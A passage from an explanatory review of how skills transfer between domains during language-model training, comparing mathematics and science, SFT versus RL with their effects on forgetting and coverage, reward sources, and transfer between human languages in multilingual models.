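A real model has too many weights for this to be practical, so the method takes the gradient for only the last four layers and compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves angles. It keeps a running average of these compressed gradients for each domain. A domain's transfer score depends on its average cosine with the other domains, rescaled so that the best domain is near 1 and the worst near 0. The method combines this score with a measure of how much the model can currently learn from the domain, which is highest when some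 of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. It then trains more often on domains with higher combined scores.

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared gradients across six domains: mathematics, code writing, logic, science, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts a program's input or output. Questions about tables were the most transferable, and mathematics and code writing were the least. The gradients for mathematics and code writing had negative cosines with those of nearly every other domain, and the most negative cosine was between the two.

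The cosines were all small, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15, but the results of direct training agreed with them. Simulation scores rose by 14.6 points after RL on tables and by 5.0 after RL on the same number of mathematics problems. Of the six domains, training on mathematics produced the smallest gains in the other domains.

The paper also compares the Transfer-Aware Curriculum with two simpler schedules, one that chose domains at random and one that started with mathematics before moving to the rest. The mathematics-first schedule tests the idea that mathematics is a good foundation for other reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 32.0% over the six domains, against 31.8% for random choice. With Llama3.2-3B, the figures were 29.7% and 29.2%. The Transfer-Aware Curriculum reached 33.9% and 31.3% while giving mathematics less than an equal share of the training.

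The gradient method has limits as a measure of transfer. It predicts the effect of one small step, and the effect of many steps can be different. Mathematics scores, for instance, rose slightly under the new curriculum even though the model practised mathematics less. The cosine is also the same in both directions, because $g_A \cdot g_B$ equals $g_B \cdot g_A$. It can show that mathematics and science pull the weights in different directions, but it can't show whether mathematics helps science more than science helps mathematics.

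### Calculation and subject knowledge

Suppose a model is asked for the final temperature when a 100-gram block of copper at 90 °C is put into 200 grams of water at 20 °C. It has to know that the heat lost by the copper equals the heat gained by the water, and how much heat each substance takes to warm by a degree. It can then solve an equation with one unknown to get about 23 °C. Practice in mathematics should help with the equation, but it won't teach the model the properties of copper.

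For models already good at mathematics, gaps in scientific knowledge seem to be the larger problem. Zheng and colleagues had human experts classify 100 wrong physics answers from Grok 3 (Think), a strong reasoning model of early 2025. Nearly 60% of the errors came from misunderstanding a concept or setting up the physical situation incorrectly, for example by ignoring friction. The rest came from misreading the question or from faulty calculation and logic. More training in mathematics would have prevented only some of the errors.

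Physics problems can also be hard for reasons other than the knowledge they require. Most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse on school olympiad problems, which take more ingenuity, than on undergraduate problems for non-physics students, which draw on more physics. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 56% on the olympiad problems and 68% on the undergraduate ones.

If mathematics training teaches a model to calculate but doesn't give it scientific knowledge, it should help most when the model also trains on science. The experiment by Liu and colleagues partly supports this. Adding mathematics to the science training data raised the GPQA score from 25.8% to 29.8%, although training on mathematics alone had lowered it. But scores on the two other science tests hardly changed, and training on a different selection of their science questions, without mathematics, gave 29.0% on GPQA.

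The two-stage experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues make a better comparison, because the logic and puzzle stages control for the extra training. Training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points, while puzzles raised it by 0.7 and logic lowered it by 0.2. Judging by the scores, they probably used the 198-question version of GPQA, so 2.5 points is about five questions. Mathematics may well help a model with science, but the effect is small.

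A more direct test would score a mathematics-trained model separately on science questions that need calculation and those that need only knowledge, because an average over all the questions can hide a gain on one kind. If the model improved only on the questions that need calculation, that would be good evidence that its skill in calculation transfers to science.

### Does science help mathematics more than the reverse?

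In the single-domain experiments that tested both directions, science training helped mathematics more than mathematics training helped science. For the Qwen model used by Liu and colleagues, science training slightly improved performance in mathematics, while mathematics training made performance in science worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that science training raised mathematics scores by 21 points and mathematics training raised science scores by 9. Zheng and colleagues tested only the effect of physics on mathematics, so their results can't show whether the effect is stronger in one direction.

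But the direction reverses when the model also trains on the subject of the test. Training on mathematics first raised the final science score by 2.5 points, while training on science first lowered the final mathematics score by 5 points. Science training seems to give no benefit in mathematics that mathematics training doesn't give at least as well. So the 21 points probably mostly reflect ability that the model already had and that any RL would have brought out.

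The content of the two domains could still produce a real asymmetry. Many science problems contain mathematics, but few mathematics problems contain chemistry, so a model that trains on science also practises some mathematics. Under the theory of identical elements, training on science should therefore help with mathematics more than training on mathematics helps with science.

Pretraining could produce the same pattern without any such difference. If a model has read a great deal of mathematics, RL on almost anything will raise its mathematics scores, and further mathematics training will mostly refine a skill it already has. Yang, Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the isolation of mathematics and code, and name Qwen3 in particular as saturated with both. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that training on logic problems helped with mathematics as much as training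 on science did, although logic problems contain almost no mathematics.

Nearly all these results come from Qwen models, so the asymmetry may be specific to that family rather than a result of how the subjects differ. Testing a model pretrained on plenty of science and very little mathematics would help distinguish the two explanations. Science training should still help mathematics more than mathematics training helps science if the content of the problems is responsible, but if pretraining is responsible, science scores should instead be the ones that rise after training on almost any subject.

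## Does it matter whether a model learns by imitation or by reward?

In the experiments on mathematics and science, Zheng and colleagues taught physics by imitation (SFT), while most of the others used reward (RL). The method may affect transfer as much as the subject does. A model that imitates another model's solutions can learn that model's habits as well as its mathematics, and lose some of its own habits.

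### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 publicly available models that developers had trained for reasoning. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group $g$, they calculated the average relative gain from training:

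$$G_g=\text{average over the tests in }g\text{ of }\left[\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{score before}}\right].$$

Their Transferability Index compares this gain with the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 50 means scores in the group rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index means they fell while mathematics scores rose.

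On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models in the published list and positive for five of the six RL models. But seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models. A base model has less instruction-following skill to lose, so the starting points could explain part of the difference.

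Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct final answers. They made one set with its "thinking" mode on, which produces long reasoning before the answer, and one with it off. For RL, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the percentages of correct answers:

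| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Medical examinations (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
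| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised every score in the table. SFT with thinking on did nearly as well in mathematics and science, but it made the model worse at programming and at all four tasks that need little reasoning.

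Some of the lowest scores probably reflect answer format more than lost knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% means the model hardly ever gave an answer the grader could use. That is still a failure for anyone who wants a one-word answer, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer tell true statements from false ones.

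The same problem inflates the index. On ACPBench, the base model scored only 10.7%, so the rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of more than 500%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 54.3% for the same base model there, so the low score probably came from the test setup. The listed scores give an index for other reasoning of about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT with thinking on (the earlier paper prints 79.6 and 68.6). Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15 for RL and zero for SFT with thinking on. RL still comes out ahead, but its transfer is modest. The index can also become very large when mathematics barely improves. SFT with thinking off raised the average mathematics score only from 27.7% to 32.3%, and its index for other reasoning is 741.5.

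### How far training moves a model

To find out why SFT did more harm, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the model. Each layer of the network turns a question into a long list of numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these lists vary most, located the average position of a set of questions along those directions, and measured how far it moved after training.

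On mathematics questions, representations shifted by an average of 8.5 in the RL model and 19.2 in the SFT model with thinking on. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the RL model averaged 53.2% on those tasks and the SFT model 21.1%. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the forgetting by itself. The direction of the shift, or what later layers do with the representations, may matter more.

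The evidence from the models' choice of tokens is clearer. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model with thinking off. On MATH500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

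They also let each trained model write an answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. If the trained model's top choice was "Wait" and the base model ranked it twelfth, the shift was eleven places. The average shift was about one place after RL and more than ten after SFT with thinking off.

In one example, a user asks for an email to tell a boss that they are quitting, with the title in double angle brackets. Only 14 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer, including the brackets themselves. In an SFT model's answer, 158 changed, among them "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many instances of "Wait". The model had learned to deliberate over mathematics, and it deliberated over the email too. (These are counts, so a longer answer will tend to have more of them.)

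A plausible reason is that RL trains the model only on its own answers, making some more likely and others less likely, which usually leaves the model close to where it started. SFT makes the model more likely to produce text that another model wrote, including phrases it would rarely have used. Huan and colleagues used no explicit penalty to keep the RL model close to the base model, so the small change came from the training itself.

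But they also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, fifty times higher for SFT than for RL. Cheng and colleagues used the same two rates. Some of the extra change after SFT may come from these larger updates. Researchers could measure how much damage imitation itself does by repeating SFT at several lower rates and comparing models that had improved equally in mathematics.

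Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for the damage in more specific skills. They built separate tests for calculation, fact retrieval, simulation (following a process over time), enumeration (listing every possible case) and diagnosis (finding an error in a flawed solution). A single problem can require several of these skills. To find the top speed of a block on a spring, for instance, a model has to recall the energy formula, follow the motion, calculate the speed and check the result.

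RL kept the five skills fairly balanced. SFT often produced a high score in calculation or diagnosis, while scores in simulation and enumeration fell below the base model's. The high diagnosis scores may partly reflect style, because the test requires an explicit self-check, often signalled by phrases such as "wait", and SFT teaches a model to write such phrases. The study is also not independent confirmation, because Bai and colleagues used the same 14-billion-weight base model and similar training, and Huan is an author of both papers.

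### Same data, different model

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the advantage of RL holds for another model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from the same mathematics collection by RL, and on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B by SFT. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen at start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma at start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
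|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
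| Spotting false statements | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

RL on the same mathematics changed the two models' scores in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though a few of the changes were under one point. Qwen improved at planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. RL also caused forgetting, lowering scores on six tests for Qwen and ten for Gemma. SFT was worse overall, lowering scores on ten tests for Qwen and all 14 for Gemma.

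Part of the contrast may arise because Qwen started as a base model, whereas Gemma had already had instruction training. In planning, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%, so they ended up almost level. Qwen may have been learning to answer questions properly, something Gemma could already do. Repeating the experiment with the base version of Gemma would separate the effect of the model family from that of earlier training.

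In one important case, Qwen scored higher on GPQA-Diamond after SFT (56.1%) than after RL on mathematics (47.3%) or RL on mathematics with 5,000 programming problems added (49.7%). But the RL model of Huan and colleagues, with the same base model and similar settings, reached 57.7%. Their RL run also did much better in mathematics, scoring 55.7% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1%. The two runs also differed in forgetting, as instruction following improved slightly in one and fell by almost seven points in the other. A comparison of SFT and RL based on one run of each is therefore less certain than it looks.

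Forgetting can be subtle, as when a model can still call a tool correctly but no longer stops when it should. On one ToolUse question, the base Qwen model correctly requested five facts about axolotls from a fact-finding tool. After RL on mathematics, it made the same request but kept writing, simulating further interaction with the tool and repeating its requests, so the grader marked it wrong.

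### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after RL on mathematics. For each problem, another language model grouped 16 answers from each version by method. The average number of different methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, eight of the base model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to be searched, and the other eight used two other methods. After RL, all 16 used binary search.

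This led them to a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $x'$ be a new task and $\mathcal{M}(x')$ the set of strategies that are valid for it. Let $\mathcal{S}(x')$ be the set that training favours, which contains the strategies with the highest value of

$$F(z)=\sum_{\text{problems } x_i \text{ that } z \text{ can solve}} c(x',x_i).$$

For each strategy $z$, this sum counts the training problems $x_i$ on which $z$ is valid, and weights each problem by its similarity $c$ to the new task. If $\pi_0$ is the probability of choosing a strategy before training, the chance of choosing a valid one after RL is

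$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\mathcal{M}(x')\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S}(x')\cap\mathcal{M}(x')\mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S}(x')\mid x')}.$$

In other words, RL removes the strategies that training did not favour and scales up the rest in proportion.

Suppose the model uses algebra with probability 0.5, an exhaustive search with probability 0.3 and a diagram with probability 0.2. Every training problem can be solved by algebra or by search, but none by a diagram. After RL, the first two strategies share all the probability, so each is divided by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8:

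| Strategies valid for the new task | Chance of a valid strategy before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra only | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Search or diagram | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Diagram only | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training therefore helps with one task, harms another and makes a third impossible. On the task it harms, the model still has a strategy that works, but it now more often chooses algebra, which doesn't work there.

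SFT behaves differently in this model because it makes only the teacher's strategies more likely. If the teacher always used search, SFT would move all the probability to search. The chance of success on the task that needs algebra would fall to zero, whereas RL would raise it to 0.625. On the task that allows search or a diagram, the chance would rise to 1. SFT is therefore riskier than RL, but it can do better when the teacher's strategy suits the new task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more than Qwen because the teacher was a Qwen model, with strategies closer to those Qwen already tended to use.

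These results depend on strong assumptions. Cheng and colleagues assume that all tasks draw on one fixed list of strategies and that training doesn't change how the network represents a problem. They also assume that the training problems don't overlap in that representation, although the result extends to some kinds of overlap. Training is assumed to continue until nothing changes, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the original model. The formula covers only the choice of strategy, so to turn it into a test score, they also assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new task. Their actual runs stopped after 200 steps, when an unfavoured strategy would have become rarer without disappearing.

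The mathematical model shows how RL could cause both transfer and forgetting, but the experiments barely test it, because almost any pattern of gains and losses fits some choice of favoured strategies. To test it properly, researchers would first need to identify which strategies solve the training problems and which solve the new tasks, then predict which scores should fall.

### Does reward teach anything new?

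If RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. In that case, the high transfer scores in the previous section would show that RL on mathematics brings out existing skills rather than teaching new ones. Researchers have tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If $p(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$ in one attempt, then

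$$\text{Pass@}N=\text{average over problems of }\left[1-(1-p(x))^N\right].$$

RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing its coverage, the range of problems it can solve. For example, a test might have two problems, one of which a model solves half the time before RL and the other once in 100 attempts. Its Pass@1 is then 25.5%, and with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If after RL it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, its Pass@1 rises to 45%, but its Pass@1024 falls from about 100% to 50%.

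According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern of gains with few attempts and losses with many, while Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged RL could widen coverage. Cheng and colleagues observed both. The table shows the results of RL on mathematics, in per cent:

| Model and test | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
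| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, coverage narrowed in five of the six cases, but the evidence is weak. The fall for Qwen on AIME 2024 comes from two of 30 problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few of those successes could be lucky guesses. The trained model also stayed ahead of the base model up to 256 attempts, which is more than most users would make.

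A programming problem gives a clearer example of lost ability. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After RL on mathematics and programming, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow, and the drop is too large to be due to chance.

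The best example of wider coverage is BoxNet, a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. After RL, Qwen could solve BoxNet puzzles that it had failed 1,024 times before. RL on mathematics raised its Pass@1024, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%, and adding programming problems to the training raised it to 67%.

Even this doesn't prove that RL created new strategies. If a model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 tries. If RL raises the success rate to once in 500, that chance becomes 87%. The strategy was there from the start but was too rare to show up. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, RL never adds a strategy, yet coverage can either widen or narrow.

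They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would probably contain some new methods too, so it would make a useful baseline.

The evidence can't settle whether RL ever creates a strategy from nothing, but the question may matter less in practice than it seems. A developer gains a great deal if a model's success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in two, wherever the strategy came from. The question matters more for transfer to fields missing from the pretraining data, where the model may have no strategy for RL to bring out.

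### Controls for the reward itself

It is also unclear whether the reward needs to be for correct answers, since any RL might make a model write longer or tidier solutions. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with artificial logic problems. Each problem gives facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", but mostly with invented words. The model must decide which of four conclusions follows. The researchers control how many steps the proof takes and which logical operations it needs, from plain "if–then" rules up to "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

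RL on logic problems with the full set of operations raised a small Qwen model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%. Training with "if–then" rules alone levelled off at about 52%. After roughly 100 training steps, the gain was 2.3 points with the simplest logic and 6.3 with the richest, so the content of the problems mattered as well as the amount of training.

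Wang and colleagues also tried SFT, and RL with rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Neither reproduced the gains. The RL result shows that extra practice at producing answers was not enough, and that the reward had to depend on correctness.

This makes the transfer more convincing, but it doesn't refute the view that RL brings out existing skills. Rewards for correct answers could work by favouring careful strategies that the model already had. Wang and colleagues used the model's non-thinking mode, and long chains of reasoning emerged during training, so some of the gain may come from restoring reasoning that the mode had suppressed. Even within the training domain, accuracy fell to chance on proofs about three times as deep as the deepest in training.

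### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

A program can check a proof or a sum, but most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For these, developers usually train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human preferences to score whole answers. Comparisons between RL with a checking program and RL with a reward model normally change both the questions and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the reward separately.

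The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, which were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects collected from the web, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model, which did not use a reference answer. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them. HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers. In both, a language model judges the trained model's answers against another model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins.

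| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

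Training on chat improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also helped with open-ended requests, but much less than training on chat did. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. Much of that rise could come from learning to give a complete answer and then stop, which a base model often fails to do.

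Better formatting of answers explains little of the gain in mathematics. On MATH500, the base model reasoned correctly but misformatted its answer on only 1.8% of problems, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. If so, chat training also rewards correct reasoning, which makes its benefit for mathematics less surprising.

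The small amount of training needed is another sign that RL brings out mathematical ability the model already has. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 chat requests, and it would be hard to learn much new mathematics from those. Scores on open-ended requests, by contrast, kept rising as Yin and colleagues added more chat.

SFT did badly here too. Training on 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%, and training on 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2%. The SFT examples came from different sources than the RL prompts, so the comparison is less controlled than the one by Huan and colleagues, but SFT did worse than RL in both.

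The judge in the open-ended tests may also favour longer or better-formatted answers, which models trained with the reward model tended to write. Chat training still scored higher than mathematics training, 77.0% to 62.8%, on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting.

Developers can train a model on both domains at once. The model reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 76.6% on Arena-Hard when trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both. But this requires a reward model that scores answers accurately, which may be possible for a chat reply but not for a ten-year research plan.

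## How well do skills carry over from one human language to another?

Russian and English text are separate domains, like physics and code, but researchers can change the language of a problem without changing the skill it requires. For example, translating a word problem about apples into Russian leaves the arithmetic unchanged. A model that has learned to do the arithmetic, and not just to continue English sentences about apples, should solve both versions.

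### Multilingual BERT

The first strong evidence of transfer between languages came from BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. One version, multilingual BERT, learned from separate collections of text in 104 languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned it on a task in one language, such as picking out the names of people and places in labelled English sentences, and tested it on the same task in another, such as Spanish. The skills carried over surprisingly well, even between languages with different scripts. They carried over best between languages with similar structure, and consistently badly between some pairs.

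*Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) tested multilingual BERT on five tasks across 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods for transfer between languages. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) traced this transfer to the model's lower layers, which convert sentences from different languages into a common form. The upper layers then do the task in much the same way for every language.

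### What one language is worth to another

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on text in one language helps a model learn to predict text in another. The researchers ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights, and produced a table of transfer between 38 languages, with 1,444 entries.

To measure the effect of Spanish on Portuguese, they trained a model with 2 billion weights on 42 billion tokens of Portuguese and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal parts Spanish and Portuguese, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If $d$ is the 42 billion tokens of the first model and $b$ the count for the bilingual one, the score is

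$$\text{transfer score}=\frac{2d-b}{d}.$$

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens. Half of those were Portuguese, so it needed as much Portuguese as the first model, and the Spanish made no difference. The score would be 0.5 if it needed only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion. Because zero corresponds to equal amounts of Portuguese, the score works like an additive design. A negative score can't be due to missing Portuguese, so the Spanish must have interfered with learning Portuguese.

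Testing every pair like this would have taken too much computation. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 or 90 entries directly (the paper gives both numbers), covering ten languages with plenty of text, such as English, Chinese and Hindi. For the rest, they took a model trained on about 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then fitted a statistical model to the measured pairs and used it to convert these changes into estimated scores. It explained 85% of the variation in measured scores left out of the fitting, but those scores came from the same ten languages, so its accuracy for a language with less text, such as Pashto, is unknown.

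Transfer is most clearly positive between close relatives: Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a summary also titled *ATLAS*, suggest that these three help so widely because the web has so much good and varied text in them. Urdu and Pashto have the worst scores, which are strongly negative with every other language, but these scores are also among the least certain because neither language is among the ten measured. In one measured case, English interferes with Chinese.

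A shared script predicts transfer best. The average score is −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones, both negative, so the languages in a typical pair interfere with each other. If these scores are on the formula's scale, a bilingual model needs about 12% more text in the target language than a monolingual model when the scripts match, and 20% more when they differ. A shared language family also helps, but less. Longpre and colleagues infer that much of the benefit comes from shared pieces of words, such as the token "nation" in English and French. Hebrew doesn't fit this explanation. Its estimated scores place it among the five best partners for 11 of the 30 languages, but it shares its script with hardly any of them.

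One language often helps another more than it is helped in return. Across all pairs, the effect of language A on B has almost no correlation with the effect of B on A (−0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differ greatly by direction. In larger models, the scores for difficult pairs are closer to zero, as one would expect if languages interfere mainly by competing for the network's limited capacity.

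### Script or ancestry?

In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues proposed that the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Half of each model's training text was Chinese, and the rest was nearly all Spanish for one and nearly all Japanese for the other. The three languages belong to different families, so under the proposal both models should have had the same loss on Chinese, but Japanese helped much more than Spanish. Japanese and Chinese share a lot of written vocabulary, so this result supports the idea that shared word pieces matter more than common ancestry.

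Cao and colleagues then measured each language's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let $v(S)$ be the fall in loss on Chinese after training on a set of languages $S$, and $K$ the total number of languages. The contribution of language $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

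A language's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, over every order in which the languages could be added. Suppose training on Chinese alone lowers the loss by 7, Japanese alone by 3, and a mixture of the two by 6.8. The improvement from Japanese is 3 if it is added first and 6.8 − 7 = −0.2 if it is added after Chinese, so its Shapley value is (3 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.4.

In this example the value is positive even though Japanese slightly harmed a model that already had Chinese. Cao and colleagues also rescale all the values to lie between 0 and 1, so their table ranks languages as partners without showing which ones interfere. The pattern of values is still very similar at different model sizes. The values from models with 50 million and 243 million weights had a correlation of 0.989, excluding each language's effect on itself. Developers could therefore use small, cheap models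 to look for good partner languages.

### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each of them, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. They described the loss in each language with the formula

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}},$$

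where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in that language. ($\phi$ here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the Shapley value.) The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data.

The fitted exponents were $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. Doubling the number of languages therefore multiplies the middle term by $2^{0.11}$, or 1.08, and the last by $2^{-0.04}$, or 0.97. Performance in each language drops a little from crowding and improves a little from the others' text. This would explain why most bilingual scores are negative even though the study finds positive transfer. The bilingual models were no larger than the monolingual ones, so crowding outweighed the benefit from the other language's text.

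To support four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs an estimated 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language (2.74 ÷ 4 = 0.685). For twice as many languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi estimate that a model needs 1.18 times as many weights and 1.66 times as much text.

The saving in compute is much smaller. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the shared model needs 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84 times as much as the original. Training four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much, so sharing one model saves only about 4%. The estimate assumes that the same amount of text is available in every language, but the collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770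 million of Swahili.

For a language with so little text, a more useful comparison is between starting from a multilingual model and starting from scratch. Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-weight models both ways on one language at a time. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results up to between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which the model trained from scratch overtook it. This comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the multilingual model. Training would have to repeat all the available Swahili text nearly 190 times to reach even the lower figure, so starting from a multilingual model is probably worthwhile for Swahili.

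### Reasoning without facts

A lower loss doesn't show that a model can reason in another language. In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected that reasoning carries over well between languages but factual knowledge does not. Most reasoning tests also require factual knowledge. To decide whether Mozart could have travelled by train, for example, a model has to know roughly when he died and when railways appeared, and then compare the dates.

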